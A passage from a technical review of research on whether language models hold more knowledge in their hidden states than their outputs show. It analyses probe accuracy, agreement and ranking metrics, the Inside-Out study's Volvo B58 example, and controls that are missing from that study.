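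| MMLU, science and maths | 65.2% | +0.2 | 89.7% | 54.7% | +0.2 | 91.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.9% | 0.0 | 98.5% | 85.0% | +0.2 | 98.0% |
| PubMedQA | 72.3% | −0.3 | 89.8% | 75.7% | 0.0 | 96.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 58.8% | +21.3 | 61.8% | 56.7% | +19.6 | 62.1% |
| BBQ, age | 83.2% | +9.3 | 84.0% | 59.9% | +29.3 | 59.2% |
| BBQ, religion | 79.6% | +0.7 | 98.5% | 67.6% | +10.6 | 79.1% |

On the five benchmarks that Park and colleagues class as knowledge tests, from MMLU humanities to PubMedQA, the probe is more accurate than the model's answers by an average of 0.5 points in Qwen and 0.6 in Llama. Nearly all of that gap comes from MMLU humanities, which includes formal logic and moral disputes as well as history. The average gap on the other four is practically zero in both models, so these probes had almost no advantage over the output on ordinary factual questions with lettered options.

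The same benchmark can show a large gap when the model's output is scored differently. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used unlettered options on ARC-Challenge and counted the one whose text had the highest probability as the model's answer. The hidden-state method averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers over fifty labelled questions, then scored new answers along that direction. It was more accurate than the output by 10 points in Llama-3.2-1B, 20 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and 22 in Gemma-2-2B. These models are smaller than the two that Park and colleagues tested, so size could explain part of the difference in results. But in the 12-model test, the hidden-state direction was always less accurate than the output with lettered options, which suggests that the scoring format matters more than size.

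The fifty labelled questions also had to include wrong answers. When Armstrong and colleagues computed the direction from the difference between a correct answer and no answer, its accuracy fell below that of the model's output in all three models, to 26% in Llama-3.2-1B. That direction mostly detected whether an answer was present rather than whether it was correct.

Park and colleagues used probes to read both the correct option and the model's eventual choice from hidden states. The probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate in later layers. On TruthfulQA in Llama, the probe for the correct option improved steadily through the layers and then levelled off, while the probe for the model's choice started lower and improved more abruptly. The two probes' directions were 60 to 80 degrees apart in the middle layers and nearly perpendicular in the later ones. Across eight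 benchmarks, wider angles were associated with lower agreement. The rank correlation was 0.98 in Llama and 0.62 in Qwen, where it was not statistically significant.

### What agreement measures

Park and colleagues treat low agreement between the right-option probe and the model as a sign of a large gap. But the two can also disagree when both are wrong, or when only the model is right. The published figures limit how often each case can occur. Let $P$ be the probe's accuracy, $M$ the model's, $A$ their agreement and $a$ the share of questions that both get right. The share on which they choose different wrong options is

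$$1 - P - M - A + 2a$$

Since this can't be negative, $a$ must be at least $(P + M + A - 1)/2$.

For Qwen on TruthfulQA, that means $a$ is at least 50%. Only the model is right on at most 8% of the questions, and only the probe is right on 21% to 30%, so the probe is right in most of their disagreements.

On GSM8k, by contrast, Qwen and its probe disagree on 40% of the questions, but the probe is only 2.5 points more accurate. In the remaining disagreements, either both are wrong with different answers, or the questions only the probe gets right are balanced by those only the model gets right. For the larger Qwen3 14B, the probe scored 56.6% and the model 63.5%, and they agreed on 63.5% of the questions. The model's output is more accurate than the probe here, although their agreement rate alone would suggest a wide gap.

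Agreement also ignores confidence. A probe that gives option B 26% and option C 25% counts as disagreeing with a model that narrowly prefers C, though neither has much of a view. Park and colleagues' other measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the full probabilities:

$$\sum_i p_M(i) \ln \frac{p_M(i)}{p_K(i)}$$

Here $p_M(i)$ is the model's probability for option $i$ and $p_K(i)$ is the probe's. This measure has the opposite weakness, because it can be large even when the model and the probe choose the same option. If a model puts all its probability on one option and the probe gives that option 58%, the divergence is about 0.55. Qwen had this value on ARC-Challenge, even though it agreed with the probe 98.5% of the time.

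Divergence and agreement can rank benchmarks in opposite orders. In Llama, divergence is smaller on BBH's algorithmic puzzles (0.23) than on MMLU's science and maths questions (0.32), but agreement is also much lower on the puzzles (62% against 91%). Neither measure can replace the difference in accuracy.

### What the labels teach the probe

A probe can learn from its training labels a rule that holds across a whole benchmark, even though the labels don't supply the facts in the test questions. The widest gaps in Park and colleagues' table are on benchmarks where such rules exist.

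BBQ is the clearest case. About half of its questions lack the information needed to answer, so the correct option is "undetermined". Llama chose that option on only 13% to 27% of questions, depending on the topic, while the right-option probes chose it on 38% to 51%. If the 13% figure is for the age questions, Llama must have wrongly given a definite answer to at least 37% of them. It got 40% of the age questions wrong, so nearly all of those errors would be of this kind.

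Llama may well represent the difference between answerable and unanswerable questions, and the probe's 29-point lead is consistent with that. But the probe also learned from thousands of labelled examples that the correct answer in this benchmark is "undetermined" half the time, and Llama did not. Telling Llama this in the prompt, or giving it a few examples, would make the comparison fairer.

A probe trained on TruthfulQA's labels can also score well by learning the dataset's shortcuts. The Qwen probe's 80.1% is close to the 79.6% that TurnTrout's decision tree could reach without seeing the question. This may be a coincidence, since Park and colleagues sampled four options per question and a linear probe on hidden states doesn't necessarily use the same cues. The probe's lead over the model's output on TruthfulQA also shrinks as models grow, from 22 points in Qwen3 4B to 14 in the 14B and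 just under 10 in the 32B, mainly because output accuracy improves faster than probe accuracy.

A low score is hard to interpret as well. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains right-option probes on four benchmarks, including the science question set SciQ, and compares them with always choosing the most common correct label. As they note, a probe that barely beats this baseline doesn't show that the information is absent. A linear probe may fail to recover it from the chosen token under the chosen prompt.

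On GSM8k, Qwen3 14B reached 63.5% accuracy, while the trained probe reached only 56.6%. The model's scores for the option symbols are an almost linear function of its last hidden state, so a linear probe on that layer could come close to 63.5% by copying the weights that produce those scores. The gap therefore reflects the probe's training data, the training procedure or the choice of layer, not a limit on what the hidden states contain.

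### Making the output follow the probe

Park and colleagues then tested whether changing the hidden state could make a model pick the option favoured by the right-option probe. Their method, KAPPA, makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the picked-option probe a chosen set of scores:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{pick}}\left(W_{\text{pick}}^\top W_{\text{pick}}\right)^{-1}\left(\alpha\, s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{pick}}\right)$$

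With $\alpha = 1$, the picked-option scores become equal to the right-option scores. But Park and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 30 when changing one layer and 10 when changing several, which amplifies the right-option scores considerably.

On TruthfulQA, changing six layers raised Llama's accuracy from 56.7% to 73.5%, closing about 86% of the gap to its probe's accuracy. The same change raised Qwen's accuracy from 58.8% to 64.1%, closing only a quarter of the gap. An older steering method, which adds the same vector to every question's hidden state, raised Llama's accuracy to 62.3%, so adjusting the hidden state separately for each question helps.

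These gains show that the later layers act on the altered scores. They are weaker evidence that the model already had the answer and failed to use it, because the intervention inserts the prediction of a classifier trained on the benchmark's labels, whether or not that prediction is correct. On GSM8k, where Qwen3 14B's probe was less accurate than its output, changing one layer raised agreement between the two from 63.5% to 73.8% but lowered the model's accuracy from 63.5% to 53.0%.

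Applying probes to benchmarks they were not trained on tests whether they detect something more general. Most transfers gave little benefit, but some related pairs did better. Probes trained on TruthfulQA raised agreement on BBQ's age questions by 5.7 points. The two benchmarks use different option symbols and different numbers of options, which rules out a simple preference for certain symbols. The gain would fit a shared tendency to avoid the tempting answer, which is useful on both benchmarks but is not knowledge of any particular fact.

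Park and colleagues also removed the options and let Qwen 2.5 7B write its answers freely, while applying probes trained on the multiple-choice version. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%, much less than the multiple-choice probe's 21-point lead might suggest. On GSM8k, accuracy fell from the unmodified model's 91.6% to 90.7%. When the unmodified model had to name an option at once, it scored only 47.8% on GSM8k, and its probe scored 50.3%. Most of what Qwen could do on these problems was not yet in the hidden state that the probe read, presumably because the model needs to write out a calculation before it reaches the answer.

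## Closed-book questions about entities

When a question has lettered options, a model only has to pick the right one, and Park and colleagues' probes had almost no advantage on ordinary factual questions in this format. A closed-book question such as "Who is the author of [X]?" is harder because the model has to produce the name itself. Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out* focuses on questions of this kind, and their probe ranked the possible answers better than every output score they tried.

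### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well a score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so the same definition applies to both probes and output probabilities. They write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The plausible answers to a question about the object are all names of the same kind of entity, here cities, and the correct ones are the object and its paraphrases, such as "The city of Paris".

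Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and an incorrect but plausible answer $\tilde{a}$. For a scoring method $S$ and a question $q$,

$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 otherwise, so $K_q$ is the share of pairs in the right order. K for a fact is the average of $K_q$ over all phrasings of the question. The stricter measure is

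$$K^*(S) = \mathbb{1}\left[K(S) = 1\right]$$

which falls to zero if a single pair is in the wrong order.

A random order has a K of 0.5 on average but rarely has a K* of 1. With two correct and four incorrect answers, it has a 1 in 15 chance of ranking both correct ones on top.

For a single question, K equals AUROC except that AUROC counts ties as half and K counts them as failures. Over a whole dataset, the two can differ widely. For example, an easy question might have nine correct candidates and one wrong one, and a hard question one correct and nine wrong. A score that gives 1 to every answer to the easy question and 0 to every answer to the hard one has an AUROC of 0.90 over the twenty answers. Its K is zero on both questions because it never ranks a correct answer above a wrong answer to the same question.

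A high K doesn't guarantee that the top answer is correct. Two correct answers (C) and three wrong ones (W) form six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The order C W W W C has a correct answer on top but a K of only 3/6, while W C C W W has a wrong answer on top and a K of 4/6. Gekhman and colleagues use this example but divide by ten, the total number of pairs, instead of six. They count every phrasing of the correct answer because a model that checks other people's answers has to recognise all of them.

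Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score $T$ satisfies

$$\overline{K}(T) > \max_{S \in \mathcal{E}} \overline{K}(S) + \Delta$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of all external scores, the bars denote averages over the facts, and $\Delta$ is a margin that excludes insignificant differences. Researchers must not fit a score's adjustable parameters, such as those of a probe, on the facts under test.

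One good internal score is enough for the left side of this inequality, so a poor probe can only make hidden knowledge harder to find. But the right side covers every possible external score, so a researcher who overlooks a good one may report hidden knowledge where there is none.

### Questions, candidates and labels

The questions come from EntityQuestions, a dataset that turns Wikidata facts into short questions. Gekhman and colleagues checked 24 relations for answers that are hard to guess and have a single, well-defined form. They ruled out capitals because there are only about 200, and birthplaces because a city, a region and a country could all be right. Five relations met both criteria, and the study used four: spouse, author, manufacturer and record label. It left out the fifth, a person's child, because it overlaps too much with spouse.

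Gekhman and colleagues also removed duplicates, questions with several gold answers, and questions that contain their own gold answer. The Volvo B58 question passed the last filter because its full gold answer, "Volvo Buses", does not appear in the question, although "Volvo" does and also counts as correct.

The tests covered three open-weight models: Llama-3-8B (1,770 questions), Mistral-7B (1,683) and Gemma-2-9B (1,735). All were versions with extra training to follow instructions. With greedy decoding, the models answered only about 21% of the questions correctly.

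The study could not score every possible answer to a question such as who someone's spouse is, so it scored a limited set of candidates. Each model generated one answer per question by greedy decoding and another 1,000 by sampling from its unmodified probabilities. More samples would probably have added little, since on author questions the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples raised the total probability of the answers found by only 0.003. The gold answer was missing on 64% of questions, and Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand.

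Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, a larger model from a different family, judged every answer that didn't match the gold answer exactly. A zero-shot prompt and an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning both worked too poorly, so the judge was given a small decision procedure. For spouse questions, it first checked that the gold answer named a person, then that the proposed answer did, then whether both names referred to the same person, and finally double-checked any rejection.

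The judge had accepted half of the 1,080 hand-checked answers and rejected the other half. Its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, was 100% for record labels, 96% for spouses, 94% for authors and 91% for manufacturers.

Gekhman and colleagues found no mistakes among the 540 rejected answers they checked, but the judge rejected so many answers in total that it could still have missed many correct ones. Zero errors in 540 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.55%. If that rate applied to the 311,324 rejected spouse answers, the judge would have missed some 1,700 correct ones, compared with about 3,400 that were labelled correct.

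Correct answers mislabeled as wrong would probably narrow the measured gap, because a score loses credit for ranking them highly, and a better score loses more. K* is especially sensitive to these errors. Spouse questions have, on average, more than 200 different wrong candidates each, and one bad label can change a question's K* from 1 to 0. Gekhman and colleagues therefore use K as their main measure.

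### A probe for comparing answers to one question

Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on one correct and one wrong answer to each question so that it would learn to compare answers. If a probe is instead trained on a model's own answers, labeled correct or wrong, most of the correct ones will belong to questions the model can answer and most of the wrong ones to questions it can't, so the probe can separate them by detecting only whether the model can answer the question.

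The correct example was a greedy answer that matched the gold answer exactly. The wrong example was picked at random from the answers the judge had rejected among 200 more sampled at a temperature of 2. The training set had 2,000 questions, 500 from each relation.

With this design, a probe could learn to detect probability instead of correctness. The correct example is always the model's greedy answer, while the wrong one comes from high-temperature sampling, so the correct answer will usually have the higher probability. Gekhman and colleagues raise the same risk about invented wrong answers. Their results suggest that their probes learned more than probability, since a probe that had learned only probability should do about as well as P(a|q), and theirs did better in every setting.

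Training the probe on 1,000 questions gave nearly the same performance as training it on 2,000, and using a separate probe for each relation led to similar conclusions. The probe also did about equally well when the prompt asked the model to verify the answer instead of presenting it as the model's own reply.

Gekhman and colleagues also checked whether facts in the training set could help with the test questions. They had already removed overlapping questions and, for spouses, made sure that no subject of a training question was the answer to a test question. For this check they used Qwen3-32B, a larger model, and trained classifiers on either the words of each question and answer or the average of the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The classifiers labelled at least 95% of the training answers correctly but only 49% to 51% of the test answers, where guessing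 gives 50%. A probe on the model's hidden states labelled 64.0% of the test answers correctly.

So the probe did not succeed by memorising training facts, but 64% is a modest accuracy for yes–no decisions. K is a different measure, and the Volvo question shows how much the two can differ.

### The Volvo B58 question, pair by pair

Gemma's candidates for the maker of the Volvo B58 include two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones. The table shows whether each score, including length-corrected P(a|q), ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in each of the eight pairs.

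| Correct answer | Wrong answer | P(a\|q) | Length-corrected | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | BMW | no | no | no | yes |
| Volvo | BMW Group | yes | no | no | yes |
| Volvo | BMW engines | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo | Stellantis | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW | no | no | yes | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW Group | no | no | tie | yes |
| Volvo Buses | BMW engines | no | no | yes | yes |
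| Volvo Buses | Stellantis | no | no | yes | yes |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

P(a|q) misranks all four pairs that include "Volvo Buses". Length doesn't explain this, because even after correcting for it, the answer scores only 0.001, the lowest of the six. The correction also removes the narrow lead "Volvo" had over "BMW Group", so K falls from 3/8 to 2/8.

P(True) ranks three of the four pairs with "Volvo Buses" correctly. In the fourth, it gives both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" 0.980, and K doesn't count a tie as a success. If ties counted as half a point, as in AUROC, P(True) would score 5.5/8.

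The probe gets all eight pairs right, but the scores in one pair are close, with 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group". If these two scores were swapped, K would drop only to 7/8, but K* would drop from 1 to 0.

The probe's highest score is 0.465, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would reject all six answers and be right about four of them. P(True) would accept both correct answers, but also "BMW" and "BMW Group", so it would also be right about four. The two scores therefore have the same yes–no accuracy on this question and differ only in how they rank the answers. Any cut-off between 0.065 and 0.080 would let the probe classify all six answers correctly, but finding it would require knowing the correct answers to this question.

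Low probe scores are not very surprising. The training set had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, all to questions the model could answer. In the test, wrong candidates greatly outnumber correct ones and the model usually fails to give a correct answer, so there is little reason to expect 0.5 to be the right cut-off.

The measured gap also depends on which candidate answers are included. All four scores put "Volvo" above "BMW engines", so a test with only those two answers would have shown no gap. Without "Volvo Buses", which Gemma never generated, only the four pairs with "Volvo" would remain. P(a|q) would rank three of them correctly and P(True) two, making P(a|q) the best external score, with a K of 0.75 instead of 0.375.

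### A relative lead of 40%

In all twelve settings (three models, four relations each), the probe had a higher average K and a higher average K* than any of the three external scores. P(True) was the best external score in every setting. The models can therefore judge a given answer better than their probability of generating it would suggest, but the probe does better still.

Gekhman and colleagues used statistical significance as the criterion for the margin $\Delta$. They split the questions in each setting into 50 groups, computed K in each group for the probe and the best external score, and compared the two with a paired t-test. All twelve differences were significant at the 5% level, for both K and K*, so they are unlikely to be due to a lucky selection of questions. But with enough questions even a tiny lead can be significant, so the size of the lead also matters.

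The probe's K was higher than that of the best external score by 57% in Gemma, 48% in Mistral and 14% in Llama, which averages to 40%. These are relative gaps:

$$\text{relative gap} = \frac{K_{\text{probe}} - K_{\text{external}}}{K_{\text{external}}}$$

The 40% gap is relative, so its size in points depends on the external score. If the external K were 0.50, the probe's K would be 0.70, a difference of 20 points; with an external K of 0.25, it would be 0.35, a difference of 10 points. On the Volvo question, the probe leads P(True) by 37.5 points, or 60% in relative terms. The abstract by Gekhman and colleagues on Google's research site gives "an average gap of 40%" without the word "relative", which a reader could easily read as 40 points.

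An average lead of 40 points is impossible with these figures. K can't exceed 1, so with a relative gap of $r$, the external K can be at most $1/(1+r)$ and the absolute gap at most $r/(1+r)$. This limit also holds for averages over the four relations. The last column of the table shows the gap if the best external score did no better than a random order.

| Model | Relative gap | Largest possible absolute gap | Absolute gap if external K is 0.5 |
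|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 57% | 36 points | 28.5 points |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 32 points | 24 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% | 12 points | 7 points |

If P(True) does at least as well as a random order for every relation, each model's absolute gap lies between the last two columns. The gap is then substantial for Gemma and Mistral and small for Llama.

The relative gap also depends on which questions the study includes. Gekhman and colleagues dropped about 8% of the questions because every sampled answer was correct, so there were no wrong answers to compare against. They mention that they could have set K to 1 for these questions instead. Suppose the average K values without them are 0.50 and 0.70. Including them with K set to 1 would raise the averages to 0.54 and 0.724. The relative gap would shrink from 40% to 34%, and the absolute gap from 20 points to 18.4.

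Llama's gap is small mostly because its P(True) score is good. The probe's lead over Llama's other two external scores is considerably larger, so a study without P(True) would have reported much more hidden knowledge in the same model. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that differences in training data, training methods or architecture could explain why models vary so much, but they didn't test these explanations.

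The prompts may also have contributed. Gemma doesn't accept a separate system prompt, the general instructions that come before a user's message. When Gekhman and colleagues joined the system and user prompts for question answering, Gemma did too poorly, so they wrote a different prompt for it. For P(True), they kept the joined version. If that prompt also hurt Gemma's performance on P(True), it would lower K for P(True) and make Gemma's gap look wider than it should.

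### Three scores in place of all of them

The definition requires the probe to beat every external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three. In early experiments they also asked the models to rate how likely an answer was to be correct, on scales from 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, but this worked poorly.

Many other scores would count as external. One could average P(True) over several wordings, or show the model two candidates side by side and ask which is right. Training a classifier on the output scores with the same 2,000 labelled questions would remove the probe's advantage of being the only trained method. One could also use lettered options, which reversed the result when Armstrong and colleagues tried them.

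A misplaced yes–no threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. P(True) is the softmax over two options, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so it ranks answers by the difference between the two logits. Moving the threshold changes which answers the model accepts but not their order, and K depends only on the order. In the logic task that Villuri and colleagues studied, the threshold was the main problem, and the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logit difference for a model with 8 billion parameters. The three models in *Inside-Out* are about the same size, but there the probe kept a clear lead in ranking. The tasks are very different, though, because a closed-book question, unlike a logic problem, doesn't contain all the information needed to answer it.

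The Volvo question also shows that combining the existing scores wouldn't always help. "BMW Group" scores higher than "Volvo Buses" on P(a|q) and on the length-corrected version, and the two tie on P(True), so no weighted average with positive weights could rank "Volvo Buses" first. A classifier could do so only by treating high probability as evidence against an answer, which would be a strange rule for most questions. A new prompt might still separate the two answers.

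### One phrasing and three small models

Although the definition averages K over all phrasings of a question, the study used one phrasing for each fact to save computation. This makes K* easier to reach than under the full definition, because a score has to rank the answers perfectly for only one phrasing. It is also unknown whether a different phrasing would have produced the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues didn't optimise their question-answering prompts, and they say a carefully written instruction might work significantly better.

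Some of the same researchers later studied how much context matters in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026). They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' written answers. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the article. They count it as known if the model usually answers each of four questions correctly, two phrasings that ask for the object and two that ask for the subject. For example, a model might be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

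By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95% to 98% of the facts, but they can't recall 25% to 33% without a reasoning step before the answer. Reasoning recovers 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encodes but doesn't know directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out some of the knowledge that seems available only through a model's internals.

That would mean a gap in *Inside-Out* partly reflects the particular question rather than a general inability to produce the fact. The evidence is indirect, because Calderon and colleagues didn't train probes or test the same questions. Their two measures also differ a lot in difficulty. A fact counts as encoded after one success with a passage of about 116 words, but it doesn't count as known if the model fails any of the four questions.

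The three models in *Inside-Out* are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, because generating, labelling and scoring so many answers takes a lot of computation. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B and 200 samples per question, Gekhman and colleagues found a relative gap of 12.5%, which can be at most 11 percentage points. This is slightly below Llama's gap and far below Gemma's. But Gemma's gap is four times Llama's even though the two models are almost the same size, so a result from one larger model is little evidence about the effect of scale. Outside researchers can't run the same test on GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro, because a probe needs hidden states and the companies don't release the models' weights.

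## Correct answers the probe ranks first but sampling almost never produces

On 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues used these questions to look for extreme cases of the gap, in which a probe scores the correct answer above every wrong one but the model almost never generates it.

### Adding the missing answer by hand

If the model never wrote the gold answer, the researchers add it to the candidates and score it like the rest. Without a correct candidate, there are no pairs of correct and wrong answers to rank, so they set K* to 0. With the gold answer added, K* becomes 1 if that answer scores above every wrong candidate.

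The probe's average K* rose in all twelve combinations of model and relation. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked first a gold answer that never appeared in the model's samples. Gekhman and colleagues also made a stricter count of questions where no sampled answer was correct, P(a|q) for the gold answer was below 0.01, and the probe ranked the candidates perfectly. These made up 7.2% of questions on average, or about 125 per model.

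The limit on P(a|q) can hardly explain the drop from 9% to 7.2%, because 1,000 samples would almost certainly include an answer with a probability of 0.01. More likely, the 9% includes questions like the one about the Volvo B58, where Gemma wrote "Volvo", which is correct, but never the gold answer "Volvo Buses".

The 7.2% makes up about 13% of the questions on which every sample was wrong. On the other 87%, the probe scored at least one wrong answer at least as high as the gold answer, so it could not pick out most of the correct answers that sampling missed.

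Under P(a|q), the insertion didn't raise the average K* in any of the twelve settings, and it could rarely have done so. If the model has already written a correct answer and K* is still 0, some wrong answer scores at least as high as a correct one, and adding another correct answer doesn't change that. If all the samples are wrong, the gold answer would need a higher probability than every wrong answer the model wrote to raise K*. If the 1,000 samples contain 220 different wrong answers, for example, at least one must have appeared five times or more, which suggests a probability of around 0.005. A gold answer with that probability would be absent from 1,000 samples only 0.7% of the time.

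The insertion lowered K* under P(a|q) in seven of the twelve settings. For example, if "Volvo" had been more probable than every wrong answer, K* would have been 1 before "Volvo Buses" was added and 0 afterward, because "Volvo Buses" has a probability near zero.

K is less strict, and under P(a|q) it rose in every setting. An answer that was never sampled can still be more probable than some that were. For example, if 10,000 wrong names each have a probability of 0.00001, about 100 of them will appear in 1,000 draws, although each is ten times less probable than an unsampled gold answer with a probability of 0.0001.

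### What 1,000 misses show

If the model writes a correct answer with probability $p$ on each draw, the chance that $n$ independent draws all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Probability per draw | Expected number in 1,000 draws | Chance that 1,000 draws all miss | Chance that 128 draws all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 37% | 88% |
| 0.003 | 3 | 5% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.004% | 28% |

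For a single question, 1,000 misses are good evidence that the probability of a correct answer is below about 0.3%, but they can't distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million. Another thousand samples per question would probably include a correct answer to some of the 125 or so questions per model, so it is fair to say that the models almost never produce these answers but too strong to say that they cannot.

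The probability also applies to only one setup, in which the model answers directly, under one prompt, at a temperature of 1. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) took questions from the same four relations and tested models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. With reasoning on, more questions had at least one correct answer among up to 100 samples. Text with no reasoning in it also helped Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model. Its accuracy on single answers rose from 45.7% to 55.4% when the researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

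Training also appears to help models produce correct answers that were missing from their earlier samples. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct short answers. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training set. With greedy decoding, the trained models correctly answered 6% to 13% of the Natural Questions test questions that they had gotten wrong before training, both with greedy decoding and in all 128 sampled answers.

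But 128 draws are a much weaker test than 1,000, because they miss an answer with a probability of 0.01 more than a quarter of the time, as the table shows. Yang and colleagues found that with 256 samples the untrained models could usually produce the facts that training had brought out, so many of those answers were rare rather than absent. The answers that Gekhman and colleagues inserted are mostly even rarer, and nobody has tested whether similar training would bring them out.

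### How often a random score would succeed

A score that carried no information would still put the inserted answer first now and then. With $n$ wrong candidates and one correct answer, a random order puts the correct answer on top with probability

$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

Judging by Gekhman and colleagues' counts, a spouse question has roughly 220 wrong candidates on average, or about 245 if the count leaves out the development set. Either way, a random score would rank the correct answer first on about 0.4% of the questions with no correct sample. That is roughly 0.25% of all questions, so the observed 9% is more than thirty times the chance rate.

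This estimate is probably somewhat low because it uses the average number of wrong candidates, and the probe is much more likely to rank the correct answer first by chance on questions with few wrong candidates. If half the questions had 20 wrong candidates and half had 430, the average would still be about 225, but the chance rate would be 2.5% instead of 0.4%. The other three relations may also have fewer candidates per question than spouses do. Still, chance alone would explain the stricter figure only if a typical question had about seven wrong candidates, and the spouse average is thirty times that.

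A random order is an easy baseline to beat, though. P(True) would be a more informative baseline because it can also score answers supplied to the model. Gekhman and colleagues compare results before and after the insertion for P(a|q) and the probe, but not for P(True). On the Volvo question, P(True) gave the unsampled "Volvo Buses" 0.980, tied for the highest score. The model may therefore assign a high P(True) to some of the answers it almost never writes.

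### The one candidate the model did not write

In this test, the model generated all the wrong answers, while the gold answer was inserted from Wikidata. A probe could rank the gold answer first by responding to this difference in source, without any information about the fact.

The probe may rank the inserted answer first because of its wording. The probe's correct training examples all matched the dataset's style, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling, which makes odd spellings and stray words more likely. The probe could have learned to favour clean, database-style names, and the inserted answer is always a name of that kind. Villuri and colleagues show that such cues can matter. When their models wrote out conclusions to logic problems, a baseline using ten surface features of the answer matched or beat probes on data unlike the training set.

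Wording could account for part of this result, but probably not all of it. The wrong candidates were sampled at a temperature of 1, and many are presumably ordinary names of people or companies. Suppose the probe rejected every badly formed candidate and ordered the rest at random. To rank the correct answer first on 13% of the questions with no correct sample, it would have to reject all but about seven of the roughly 220 wrong answers. If 20 well-formed wrong answers remained, it would succeed on only about 5% of these questions.

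Probability is a less likely explanation. The correct answer was usually the more probable one in the training pairs, so a probe that had learned to detect probability would rank the inserted answer near the bottom, because that answer is extremely improbable.

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that correctness probes mostly track the total probability the model gives an answer, summed over all its phrasings. Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, with the more probable answer in each pair as the positive example. These probes still tended to select correct answers on new questions. But the probe in *Inside-Out* sometimes ranks a correct answer first even when it never appears in 1,000 samples, which suggests that the total probability of all its phrasings is probably below 0.3%. The two results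 do not directly conflict, because Yu and colleagues measured probability over listed options. A model may give an answer a high probability when it appears in a list and almost none when the model has to produce it unprompted.

Another possibility is that unfamiliar text produces unusual hidden states. A linear probe can give extremely high or low scores to inputs far from its training data. The published results don't rule this out for the inserted answers.

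A control could insert wrong answers that, like the gold answer, the model did not write. This would do much to settle the matter. For a spouse question, the wrong answers could be the gold answers to other spouse questions, excluding any that appeared among the samples. They would have the same origin, style and low probability as the real gold answer, and differ mainly in being false. If the probe ranked them first on well under 1% of questions, the inserted-answer objection would largely fail. If it ranked them first about as often as the true ones, the 9% would not be evidence of hidden facts.

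Matching the wrong names to the real spouse by nationality, period and profession would make the control stricter. The real spouse of a Japanese actor is more likely to have a Japanese name than a person drawn at random from the dataset, so a probe could score the real name higher just because it is more plausible.

The same control would test what "perfect" knowledge means here. In practice, the probe has to score the gold answer above only the few hundred wrong answers that the model happened to write, so it could still give a higher score to a plausible wrong answer that was never sampled.

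*Inside-Out* does not include this control, and no later study appears to have run it. *LUMOS* again pairs a correct answer from the dataset with a wrong answer from the model when one is available, so the two answers still differ in origin. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) comes closer. It adds the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trains the probe to detect whether that word fits. Each answer appears with both words, so its length and style alone can't reveal the label. But the model wrote the answers in that study, and it remains untested whether the method would still pick out correct answers that the model never wrote.

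### Correct samples marked as wrong

The test also relies on the judge model to find every correct answer among the samples. If the judge rejects a correct paraphrase, the test can wrongly count the question as one the model never answered correctly.

The Volvo question shows how this could produce a false case. Gemma generated "Volvo", and the judge accepted it. If the judge had rejected it, the question would have met all three conditions of the stricter count, even though Gemma had generated a correct answer. No sample would have counted as correct, the inserted gold answer "Volvo Buses" would still have ranked first because the probe scores it highest, and the probability of those exact words is far below 0.01.

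The human check of the judge was too small to rule out rare errors. With hundreds of rejected answers per question, even an error rate of one in a thousand would leave about one wrongly rejected answer for every five spouse questions. These errors would probably cluster on questions where the model wrote many variants of the correct name, and such a question would become a false case only if the judge missed every variant. A missed paraphrase can also hide a real success, because the gold answer then has to outscore a correct answer marked wrong.

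Errors in the dataset would mainly affect the 56%. If Wikidata lists only one of a person's two marriages, a model that names the other spouse gets no credit. There is no obvious reason a probe would rank an incorrect gold answer first, so such errors should add few cases to the 7.2%. Manually checking the highest-scoring candidates on the roughly 125 questions per model would take little work and remove most of the doubt about the judge.

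### Correct tokens that greedy decoding passes over

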